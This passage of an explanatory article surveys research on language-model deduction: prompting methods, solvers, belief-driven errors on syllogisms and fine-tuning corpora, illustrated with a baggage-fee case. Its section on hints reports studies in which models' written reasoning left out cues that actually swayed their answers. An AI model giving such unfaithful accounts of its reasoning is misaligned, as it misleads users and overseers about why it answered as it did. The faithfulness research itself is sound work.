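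Rameshkumar and colleagues also read 20 of R1's chains of thought that ended in the wrong answer, "no path". In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a necessary link partway along, and in the other 5 it had missed a branch at the start. After that, it reasoned correctly along the wrong branch, much as GPT-3 did in PrOntoQA.

How much this matters outside the test depends on how often real problems are this deep. In a collection of mathematical proofs, half had at least about 16 lines and a quarter at least about 32, which would put many of them in the range where the models failed. But line count is only a rough measure of lookahead, since many lines have an obvious next step. In large knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, most connections were well within the models' range, and a question about one suitcase probably is too. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, so current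 ones may fail only at greater depths. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses modified problems of this kind for training, because real examples with very large lookahead are rare.

### Selection-Inference: pick premises, infer, repeat

If models are good at single steps and bad at choosing them, a program can take over some of the choosing. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, split every step of a deduction into two calls to a language model. For Ben's skis, the first round goes like this:

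1. **Selection.** The model receives the facts, the rules, the question and a few worked examples of good selections. It does not write anything. Instead, the program computes how probable the model finds each statement as the next piece of text, and takes the most probable, say "the skis are sports equipment". It adds that statement to the prompt and scores the statements again, which should yield rule 1.
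2. **Inference.** A fresh prompt contains only the two selected statements, with worked examples of single inferences. The model writes "The skis count as a checked item."
3. **Update.** The program adds this sentence to the facts and starts the next round.

The second round should select the new fact, the weight, Ben's status and rule 4, and infer that Ben pays $100.

In early trials, the researchers let the model write out its selection freely, and it often made up facts. Restricting the model to scoring existing statements prevents this. The inference call leaves out the question, so the model cannot jump to the answer that the question suggests. The final answer therefore depends on the written steps, whereas an ordinary chain of thought can contain errors that don't affect the answer.

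The selection call can still choose rule 3, which would add a true but useless fact about labels. The method also has no test for whether the deduction is finished. Creswell and colleagues ran a fixed number of rounds and took the last inference as the answer, so with one round Ben would learn only that the skis are a checked item. A follow-up, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022), kept the requirement that selections come from the given text.

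With Selection-Inference, a model with 7 billion parameters scored almost three times as high on ten reasoning tasks as when it answered directly, and almost twice as high as with a chain of thought. It often beat a model with 280 billion parameters. The starting point was low, however, since even the larger model had averaged only 13.6 percent above chance when answering directly on 38 multiple-choice logic tasks.

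### LAMBADA: work backwards from the goal

Selection-Inference works forwards from the facts towards the goal, and in each round it must choose among all combinations of facts and rules. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead uses backward chaining, a standard method in older AI systems, which starts from the goal and searches for rules that could establish it.

LAMBADA does this with four prompted modules. Fact Check looks for a fact that settles the goal. If there is none, Rule Selection finds the rules whose conclusions match, and Goal Decomposition turns a rule's conditions into sub-goals. The procedure then calls itself on each sub-goal. For "Ben pays $100", it runs as follows:

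| Goal | What the modules find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ben pays $100 | No fact settles it; rule 4 matches and gives three sub-goals | Depends on the sub-goals |
| The skis count as a checked item | No fact settles it; rule 1 matches and gives one sub-goal | Depends on the sub-goal |
| The skis are sports equipment | A stated fact | Proved |
| The skis are over 23 kg | A stated fact | Proved |
| Ben does not have gold status | A stated fact | Proved |

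Once all the sub-goals are proved, the fourth module, Sign Agreement, compares the goal with the conclusion of rule 4. They agree, so the answer is "proved". If the goal had been "Ben does not pay $100", they would have disagreed and the answer would have been "disproved". The proof never uses rules 2, 3 and 5, because no goal or sub-goal concerns cases, labels or handlers.

Working backwards also gives the search a natural place to stop. If Ben's status were missing, no fact or rule would settle the last sub-goal and, with no other rule to try, LAMBADA would correctly return "unknown". A depth limit keeps the search from running indefinitely, but a limit that is too low also produces "unknown". Ben's case needs a limit of two, because with a limit of one the search would stop before it could use rule 1.

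Kazemi and colleagues tested the method with PaLM on problems of up to five steps. It was substantially more accurate than a chain of thought or Selection-Inference, and much less likely to reach the right label through a faulty proof. It also needed fewer calls to the model than Selection-Inference. But the advantage depends on how many rules can lead to the same conclusion. If thirty rules could lead to a $100 charge, a backward search might have to try them all. LAMBADA tries short rules first because they have fewer conditions to prove.

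### Symbolic-Aided chain of thought: keep a record

Both of these methods call a model many times. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, tried to get a similar discipline from a single prompt. They number every given sentence and show the model worked examples in a notation that resembles computer code. F stands for the act of inferring something new, and KB ("knowledge base") is a running list of what the model has established. Adapted to Ben's case, the first round might read:

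```
KB = {skis are sports equipment, skis are over 23 kg, Ben has no gold status}
=> F(KB(skis are sports equipment), Rule1) => skis are a checked item
=> F(KB(skis are sports equipment), Rule2) => skis need a hard case
=> F(KB(skis are over 23 kg), Rule3) => skis get a heavy label
KB = {..., skis are a checked item, skis need a hard case, skis get a heavy label}
```

In the next round rule 4 applies, and the model adds "Ben pays $100". The model ends with a line that begins "Validate", in which it compares the question with the list and answers true, false or uncertain.

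The examples teach a breadth-first search, which takes every available step before going deeper. The model therefore also draws useless conclusions, but they do little harm because the useful one stays on the running list of conclusions. The list also prevents loops, since the model doesn't add a conclusion that is already there. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the list from the prompt, the model performed worse.

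They tested the method on problems that need up to five steps from ProofWriter, a set of generated problems in simple English whose answers are true, false or unknown. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 57.8 percent correctly with an ordinary chain of thought, slightly below the 60.0 percent it reached with a direct answer, and 78.7 percent with the symbolic version. Most of the gain came from "unknown" problems that the model had previously labelled true or false. GPT-4 improved from 67.4 to 77.1 percent.

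The notation was less successful on FOLIO, a set of expert-written problems about realistic subjects, where Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 74.0 to 65.2 percent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that ordinary chains of thought benefit from outside knowledge on FOLIO, while the symbolic format restricts the model to the stated rules.

A program can also keep the record. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning*, Ansell and Toney-Wails (2026) had small models from OpenAI and Google play the board game Clue, in which players work out three hidden cards from what others show them. In their final accusations, the models named 24 to 30 percent of the cards correctly without help, and 96 to 100 percent when they had a table that a program updated every turn. The program did more than aid memory, however, because it also ruled out cards and notified the player when only one solution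 remained.

### Leaving the deduction to a solver

The remaining option is to have a separate program do all the deduction. In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates the problem into a formal language, a solver works out the answer, and an interpreter puts the result back into English. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) does the same with a prover for first-order logic, and takes a vote over several translations.

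For Ben, let S stand for "the skis are sports equipment", and keep the earlier letters C (checked), O (over the limit), G (gold status) and P (pays $100). The translation is

S → C
(C ∧ O ∧ ¬G) → P
S, O, ¬G

and the question is whether P follows. One way for a solver to find out is to add ¬P to the list and look for a contradiction. S gives C, then C, O and ¬G give P, and P contradicts ¬P. So P must be true. If adding P led to a contradiction instead, P would be false. If neither addition does, the answer is "unknown". That is what happens if Ben's status is missing, since the solver can make all the statements true either with a gold card and no charge or without a gold card and with one.

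The solver makes no invalid steps, and it can search problems of this size exhaustively, so misleading steps don't affect its answer. The weak point is the translation, and *Logic-LM* guarantees sound reasoning only if the translation is correct. If the language model writes the conclusion of rule 1 as "CheckedItem" and the condition in rule 4 as "CheckedBag", the solver treats them as unrelated symbols, although a person would see that they mean the same thing. Rule 4 then never applies, and the solver returns "unknown" without warning that anything went wrong.

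Wang, Seggoju and Paschke found that duplicate definitions of this kind caused most of the errors when strong models did the translating. Weak models often failed earlier, by producing formulas the solver could not read. Small versions of R1 wrote prose solutions instead of the requested formulas. GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, scored 98.8 percent on ProofWriter with a chain of thought but only 45.0 percent with a solver.

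In 2023, using a solver had a clear advantage. On ProofWriter with GPT-4, *Logic-LM* scored 11.6 percentage points higher than a chain of thought, and *LINC* scored 26 points higher. In the 2026 comparison by Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, the gain was between 0.1 and 2.2 points for the four leading models tested. Part of this difference comes from the set-up, because the earlier systems could revise their translations or vote on them, while the 2026 comparison allowed only one attempt. The main reason is that the models' own chains of thought now score above 96 percent on these problems, which leaves little room for improvement.

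*LINC* also reports that its mistakes differed greatly in kind and frequency from those of chain-of-thought prompting. Running both and comparing the answers might therefore catch errors that either method would miss alone.

### How accuracy falls with depth

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke tested deductions longer than five steps by generating new problems with up to 17. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

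| Steps in the proof | Chain of thought | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 |

At 14 to 17 steps, the solver method kept 76.7 percent of the accuracy it had at 1 or 2 steps, while chain of thought kept 62.2 percent. The solver's deductions do not get worse with depth, but the translation does because a longer problem has more terms that the model must name consistently.

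The totals obscure large differences between kinds of problem. At the greatest depth, chain of thought was right on 94.1 percent of the problems whose correct answer was "undetermined", but on only 42.7 percent of those where the statement was true and 29.4 percent of those where it was false. The solver method scored 98.3, 58.3 and 56.5 percent on the same three groups. A model that answers "undetermined" after failing to find a proof is marked correct whenever no proof exists. On problems where the statement could be proved or disproved, chain of thought was right only about a third of the time, compared with well over 90 percent at 1 or 2 steps.

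This looks more like missed proofs than invented ones, and a separate analysis of 169 wrong answers from GPT-5 partly supports that reading. A panel of four language models classified the errors. Invented facts made up about half of the errors in deductions of 1 or 2 steps but only 5 percent in those of 14 to 17 steps, where 82.5 percent were reasoning errors. But that category includes misread premises, invalid inferences and other mistakes, so the figure doesn't show how often the model just chose the wrong next step.

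Distractors had a smaller effect than depth. On problems with 6 to 9 steps, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke added rules that led to irrelevant conclusions. As they added more, chain-of-thought accuracy fell from 83.0 to 77.0 percent and solver accuracy from 86.7 to 83.7 percent. Adding facts about other people barely changed the accuracy of either method.

The comparison may overstate the solver's advantage. A program built each problem from a logical skeleton before a language model put it into English, so every problem was certain to translate neatly back into logic. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke say that the advantage should count as an upper bound. A tariff written for passengers has no such skeleton, so it may not translate as neatly.

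### Long proofs that a computer has checked

AI systems can reach greater depth than any of these tests shows. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the startup's research system used a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

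Lean is a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. A person or program still has to find useful steps. In a research proof, the possible next steps are practically unlimited because a prover can introduce new definitions and intermediate results at any point.

These systems could search far more than the models in the tests. Rameshkumar and colleagues gave a model one attempt at each problem, and Wang, Seggoju and Paschke allowed a single pass. By contrast, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on the computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, that OpenAI published in September 2026 (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). A system on that scale can follow many wrong branches and still succeed if one attempt leads to a proof.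 The collapse at a lookahead of 32 therefore applies to particular models answering in a single attempt, which is also how an airline would probably use them.

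## Answers that do not come from the stated rules

A model that has read about baggage fees in general might guess that checking overweight skis costs $100. If Ben's airline charges $100, the answer is right, and the model can add a plausible explanation. But it hasn't applied the airline's rules, and it would give the same answer if those rules set the fee at $40.

A model can give an answer that doesn't follow from the stated rules, either because it relies on information about the world from its training or because the steps it writes have little effect on its answer. Researchers test for these two problems differently.

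### Valid but unbelievable

Psychologists have long studied the effect of belief on reasoning with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these examples:

| Type | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, unbelievable | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. | Whales walk. |
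| Invalid, believable | All flowers need water. Roses need water. | Roses are flowers. |

The first conclusion, that whales walk, is false only because the first premise is false. Every statement in the second argument is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. By the same reasoning, mice would be insects, because all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen.

A content effect is a difference in accuracy caused by an argument's subject matter rather than its form. People show a strong content effect. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, participants accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90 percent of the time.

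Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, looked for the same effect in five models from Google and OpenAI. They wrote 12 sets of four syllogisms. The syllogisms in each set concerned the same three things, such as reptiles, animals and flowers, and covered every combination of valid or invalid with believable or unbelievable. The models had to choose between "valid" and "invalid" without writing any reasoning. In a later version of the study, 625 people answered the same kinds of questions.

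The people and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. Their main mistake was to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 relied more on believability than on validity. A few worked examples improved the models' accuracy slightly but did not remove the effect of belief.

The researchers also used the Wason selection task, which resembles checking whether people comply with a policy. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over D and 7, because only a D without a 3 can break it, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, although the logic is the same.

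In this study, people performed no better than chance overall on the card task, though the slowest 15 percent beat chance on realistic rules only. The models generally outscored the people and tended to do better on realistic rules, but the difference was only marginally significant for two of the five models. A model that can check a familiar policy may therefore fail on an arbitrary one with the same structure.

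### What written reasoning changes

These models answered directly, without step-by-step reasoning. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) compared direct and step-by-step answers to 1,280 syllogisms in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements by two of Alibaba's Qwen models on the syllogisms kept for testing. Qwen3-14B is a reasoning model.

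| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the content effect as the drop in accuracy when belief conflicts with logic, calculated separately for valid and invalid arguments and then averaged. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, the two drops were 39.1 and 30.5 points, an average of about 35. Written reasoning reduced the effect to about 10 points for this model, and from 21 points to less than 2 for Qwen3-14B.

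Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. They averaged the states just before the model answered "valid", did the same for "invalid", and took the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using true and false statements.

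The two directions were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Adding the plausibility direction to a model's state could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid". The directions also overlapped with step-by-step prompts, so written reasoning seems to help a model work around the confusion without removing it.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step answers frequently keep the bias found in direct answers. In one example, a model wrote out its reasoning and then accepted the conclusion that no birds are cows. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, because knowing that some mammals are not birds does not rule out a bird that is a cow.

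The best models of 2025 rarely made such mistakes on syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 arguments and measured the gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and belief agreed and arguments where they conflicted. The gap was below 2 points for four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B. The 28-point gap for Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, a reasoning model, looks like a severe content effect.

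However, that figure probably has little to do with belief. Half of the arguments used nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues counted their conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group were invalid, while 58 of the 78 in the "conflict" group were valid. A model that rejected every argument, believable or not, would therefore score 78 percent on the first group and 26 percent on the second. The Qwen model rejected more than half of the valid arguments, which alone would produce a gap of about 30 points.

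### Common knowledge and unusual rules

In a test of pure logic, any influence of belief on an answer counts as an error. That standard doesn't work for applying baggage rules, because whoever applies them has to supply the premise that skis are sports equipment.

The tariff might also include a rule that folding bicycles do not count as sports equipment. The model should use common knowledge only to fill gaps in the rules, so it has to follow this rule even though most people would call a bicycle sports equipment. If the tariff had no such rule, the model should call it sports equipment too.

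A model can use too little common knowledge and answer "unknown" for Ben's skis, or use too much and charge for the bicycle as sports equipment. Excluding belief altogether prevents only the second error. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that translates syllogisms into formulas and uses a solver to judge them. The solver processes only symbols, so beliefs can't affect its answer, but it also has no information about what skis are. Nguyen and colleagues ran into a similar problem when their symbolic prompt lowered a model's accuracy on the realistic problems in FOLIO.

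Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models have content effects because most of the text they learn to predict is believable, so expecting believable conclusions makes their predictions more accurate. They also raise the possibility that models copy human mistakes. Expecting believable conclusions would help a model answer correctly about an airline with ordinary rules, so the habit is hard to detect there. A better test would change one rule to something unusual, such as a limit of 19 kg, and check whether the answers change with it.

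### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Even if a model writes a flawless deduction, its answer may have come from something else. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. In the notation used earlier, p(a | x, r) is the chance of answer a given the question x and the written reasoning r. If this chance is the same whatever r contains, the written reasoning does not affect the answer.

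In an early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples that favoured a particular answer, for instance by always giving the correct option the same letter. The models' answers followed the pattern, but their written reasoning gave other grounds and didn't mention the pattern. Because the researchers had planted the cue, they could show that it changed the answers. Such an experiment can't measure how often hidden influences affect answers when nobody has planted a cue.

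*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes tests that interfered with the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model as it answered multiple-choice questions from eight sets. In one test, the researchers cut the model's chain of thought short after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

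The written steps clearly mattered on one question, which says that 30 percent of a population own a television and that 24 percent of those own at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 7.2 percent of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent and, since that wasn't an option, chose 4.67 percent.

The table shows results for four of the eight sets. The last two columns give, roughly, the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers intervened.

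| Question set | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) | Changed after cutting | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the science questions, the model mostly gave the same answer it would have given without a chain of thought. On LogiQA, the set closest to deduction, the chain raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on it more than in any other set except AQuA. Comparing accuracy with and without a chain therefore can't show how much the model uses what it writes.

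If a model's answer changes after a researcher corrupts a reasoning step, the model was using that step or something that followed from it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the mistake or corrected it later in the chain. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), whose test problems include PrOntoQA deductions, rules out later correction by deleting everything after the corrupted step. With or without this deletion, the test does not show whether the original steps were valid.

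### Hints that a model uses but does not mention

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the idea of a planted cue to reasoning models. They put hints about the answer in the questions and checked whether the models acknowledged the hints they had used. A later study, *Lie to Me* (2026), reports that DeepSeek's R1 acknowledged them only 39 percent of the time. It also found that models acknowledged hints more often in their internal reasoning than in the answer text, so a user who sees only the answer would miss some of the acknowledgements.

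Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept that models often leave hints out of their chains of thought. In their tests on three small models, at least 80 percent of the chains written after a successful hint did not mention it. But they argue that a short text can't record everything that influenced an answer, so an incomplete chain may still contribute to the answer.

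Suppose the prompt for Ben's case includes the remark "the supervisor thinks Ben owes nothing". The model writes "Skis count as hand baggage, so no fee applies" and answers $0, without mentioning the supervisor. We can test whether that sentence matters by deleting the remark from the prompt, keeping the sentence, and asking for the answer again. If the model is now more likely to answer $0 than it was with the reasoning it wrote before the remark was added, the remark influenced the answer at least partly through the sentence.

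Zaman and Srivastava measured this as

indirect effect = p(a | x, rₕ) − p(a | x, r)

where x is the question without the hint, a is the hinted answer, r is the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and rₕ is the reasoning it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. It was sometimes larger than the direct effect, which they measured by adding the hint and keeping the original reasoning. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect was negative for hints hidden in the prompt's metadata, so there the written reasoning worked against the hint.

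Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question. With the professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50 percent, and extra attempts hardly helped with less obvious hints. This supports the idea that some omissions are a matter of selection, but Ben would normally get only one explanation. The program that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent. They repeated two of their other tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

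A hint test measures whether a model reports a known influence, while the indirect effect shows whether the written steps carried some of that influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes a more detailed version, in which researchers restart the model at different points in its reasoning to find the sentences through which a hint acts.

Justifying an answer by the rules is different from explaining how the model reached it. An inspector can reject "skis count as hand baggage" by reading the tariff, without knowing about the supervisor. Likewise, if every step follows from the airline's rules and the facts, Ben owes $100 whatever led the model to write those steps. But the airline can't tell from a valid proof in Ben's case what the model will do when a supervisor's remark suggests a different answer.

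### Right labels on deduction problems

Few of these experiments used problems where a program could check each step. This matters because GPT-4 gave far more correct labels than correct proofs on the Hitachi problems. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the same issue in newer models, using 500 problems from the Hitachi group's 2024 corpus (FLD) and 500 five-step problems from ProofWriter. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

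| Model | Problems | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 66.1 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | ProofWriter | 72.0 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FLD | 74.8 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | ProofWriter | 62.4 | 61.0 |

Ling and colleagues left out the "unknown" problems, so guessing would score 50 percent. Leaving them out makes the labels easier to interpret, but it excludes cases like Ben's when his status is missing. Written reasoning helped in three of the four comparisons. As with LogiQA, however, we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the written reasoning produced a particular answer.

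Ling and colleagues also asked whether models reason badly because they are unsure of the answer. On other sets of problems, they gave four models the correct answers and found no consistent improvement in reasoning quality or in the models' ability to spot faulty steps. On school mathematics, reasoning quality fell slightly. So knowing the correct answer doesn't seem to be enough for a model to get the steps right.

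Their remedy is to generate five chains, keep the steps that tend to recur, and have the model write a new chain from those. With this method, GPT-5.4-nano reached 96.2 percent accuracy on ProofWriter, compared with 87.0 percent for a plain vote over ten chains. The gain probably came from the rewriting rather than from agreement between chains, because in a separate comparison the method did slightly better with one chain than with five (97.8 against 97.2 percent). Ling and colleagues report that the new chains also scored higher on automatic measures of quality, but those measures assess qualities such as fluency and closeness to the problem text, not whether each step is a valid deduction.

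### When a model has to use its steps

Written steps are more likely to affect a model's answer when the problem is harder. Lanham and colleagues asked models to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, and compared their answers with and without written steps. The more numbers there were, the more often the steps changed the answer. Larger models depended on the steps less than smaller ones did on the same sums, presumably because they could do more of the addition without writing it out.

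This fits the theory that long deductions need written steps. A model that correctly proves a long chain of results has probably used its earlier lines to find the later ones. This inference is weaker when the model gives only a label, since it can guess "proved" or "unknown" however long the proof would be. Depending on the steps also has a drawback, because an early mistake will carry through to the answer, as it did with the televisions.

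A strong model may not need its steps in a case as short as Ben's. The explanation it gives Ben may justify the charge well, but there is little reason to assume that the explanation produced the answer.

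## Fine-tuning on deduction corpora

A prompt can only draw on what a model has already learned about deduction from human writing. Morishita and colleagues argue that human writing is a poor source for learning deduction, because people usually think by reflex and seldom write out every logical step. A deduction corpus contains many proofs with every step written out, and fine-tuning on it makes the model more likely to write similar proofs.

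What a model learns from a deduction corpus depends on how the examples vary. If every training example of modus ponens were about luggage, a model might learn a rule that applies only to luggage, which would fit the examples as well as the general rule does. Morishita and colleagues at Hitachi make this point in their 2024 paper with examples that all mention the Earth. People tend to guess the simpler, more general rule, but it is unclear whether a language model will. The group therefore fills the patterns with arbitrary content, so that the examples have little in common except their logical form.

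### The first corpora

This line of work began with *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020), which introduced a corpus called RuleTaker. A program invents a few facts and if-then rules, works out everything that follows from them, and puts the result into simple English. In one problem, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green. The model only has to answer whether "Bob is green" is true or false.

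Clark and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to classify these statements. It labelled 97.6 percent of five-step problems correctly after training on problems of up to three steps, but only 12.3 percent after training on problems of at most one step. The lower score is far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, probably because the model had learned to treat anything it couldn't derive quickly as false.

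High scores on randomly generated problems don't show that a model can solve the hardest ones. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) shows that RuleTaker's rule language is NP-complete, so no known fast method solves every problem in it. The paper also builds deliberately hard rule sets for testing models.

RuleTaker also uses a closed-world assumption, under which anything that doesn't follow from the facts and rules counts as false rather than unknown. If Ben's status were missing, "Ben has gold status" would count as false, and Ben would owe $100 for the skis. The check-in agent uses the same default.

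*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) added a version of the problems with the label "unknown" and trained T5 to write proofs as well as answers. On the original true-or-false problems, T5 answered 99.3 percent of the five-step questions correctly and gave a correct proof for 86.4 percent. The paper also tested a second method, in which the model writes a one-step conclusion and a program adds it to the facts, repeating until nothing new follows. The program then looks for the hypothesis among the conclusions, so the answer depends on the written steps, as it does in Selection-Inference.

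A third corpus, the Artificial Argument Corpus, has only single-step arguments but many more patterns. In *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020) wrote 71 patterns by hand, based on eight simple forms familiar from critical-thinking courses, and filled them with football clubs, relatives and brands of shampoo. They trained GPT-2 on three of the simplest forms, then asked it to complete an argument of a different form: "Every philosopher is mortal. Hermes is not mortal. Therefore, Hermes...". The 762-million-parameter version wrote "is not a philosopher" in all 100 attempts, compared with 2 in 100 before this training.

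A version with 117 million parameters, trained on the same arguments, also got it right only twice. One of its other completions was that Hermes "is not an infrequent user of Neutrogena shampoo". Betz and colleagues conclude that a model needs some general language skill before it can apply a pattern to new material.

Their training raised accuracy by 5 to 17 points on the GLUE diagnostics, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. It had no effect on LogiQA, which uses questions from a Chinese civil-service examination, or on a test of identifying the unstated premise in an informal argument. The second failure matters for baggage rules because "skis are sports equipment" is this kind of unstated premise.

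### Building a problem from the axioms

The proofs in RuleTaker use two if-then deduction rules, and Betz and colleagues picked their patterns by hand. For FLD (Formal Logic Deduction), the 2023 Hitachi corpus, Morishita and colleagues started from the axioms of first-order logic, which are the basic rules for "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some". The table shows how the program builds a small problem.

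| Stage | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward steps | Picks a rule at random, then attaches another rule that uses its conclusion as a premise | "F, and if F then G, so G", followed by "G, H, so G and H" |
| Backward steps | Picks one of the starting premises and attaches a rule that proves it | "F and K, so F" |
| Distractors | Adds formulas that resemble the real premises | "If G then F" |
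| Wording | Picks a sentence template for each formula and fills it with random content | F: "the hamburger runs"; G: "Peter answers"; H: "the year ends"; K: "an earthquake occurs" |

The finished problem has four facts:

- The hamburger runs and an earthquake occurs.
- If the hamburger runs, then Peter answers.
- The year ends.
- If Peter answers, then the hamburger runs.

The hypothesis is "Peter answers and the year ends". The proof extracts the statement about the hamburger from the first fact, applies modus ponens to derive "Peter answers", and joins this with "the year ends". It has a depth of three and doesn't need the fourth fact.

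This version has the label "proved". To make a "disproved" problem, the program keeps the facts and negates the hypothesis, giving "It is not true that Peter answers and the year ends". To make an "unknown" problem, it removes some of the facts that the proof needs. Without the first fact, for example, the remaining facts are not enough to determine whether Peter answers. Each label applies to a third of the problems.

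Most problems in the corpus are more complicated than this one. Each letter can stand for a combination of up to three statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", and a problem can have around 20 distractors. Some distractors come from a separate proof with a different conclusion and can mislead a model, as the rule about heavy labels could in Ben's case.

### Why train on the axioms

The reason for using axioms is that they yield every valid rule, by Gödel's completeness theorem. For example, they yield the rule that joins two conditionals, "if F then G, and if G then H, so if F then H". To derive it, we suppose F. Modus ponens gives G, and a second use gives H. Since H followed from supposing F, we can drop the supposition and conclude "if F then H".

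A model that has learned the axioms could therefore, in principle, reproduce any deduction that uses other rules. The two rules in RuleTaker do not guarantee this, because no sequence of if-then steps can produce a proof by contradiction.

But the theorem only guarantees that a derivation exists. It puts no useful limit on the derivation's length and gives no method for finding it quickly. In the example, three small steps replace one that most people would take at once, and a long argument made of such rules grows accordingly. A model trained on axioms has fewer rules to learn but longer proofs to write, and the theorem alone doesn't show whether that is worthwhile.

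### What carried over to other corpora

Morishita and colleagues tested this with T5-base, a small version of T5. The model writes a proof one step at a time, stating the facts it uses and the conclusion it draws, until it proves or disproves the hypothesis or stops without doing either. They trained it on 30,000 problems from one corpus, used 300 problems from another to adapt it to the new style of proof, and measured its proof accuracy on the second corpus.

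The six target corpora are three versions of RuleTaker and three Hitachi corpora that differ in their rules. The table shows the average percentage of correct proofs for each group.

| Trained on | RuleTaker targets | Hitachi targets | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deduction corpus | 63.5 | 61.7 | 62.6 |
| RuleTaker | 90.7 | 66.3 | 78.5 |
| Hitachi, if-then rules only | 74.9 | 79.3 | 77.1 |
| Hitachi, critical-thinking rules | 73.8 | 75.0 | 74.4 |
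| Hitachi, axioms | 78.2 | 84.5 | 81.3 |

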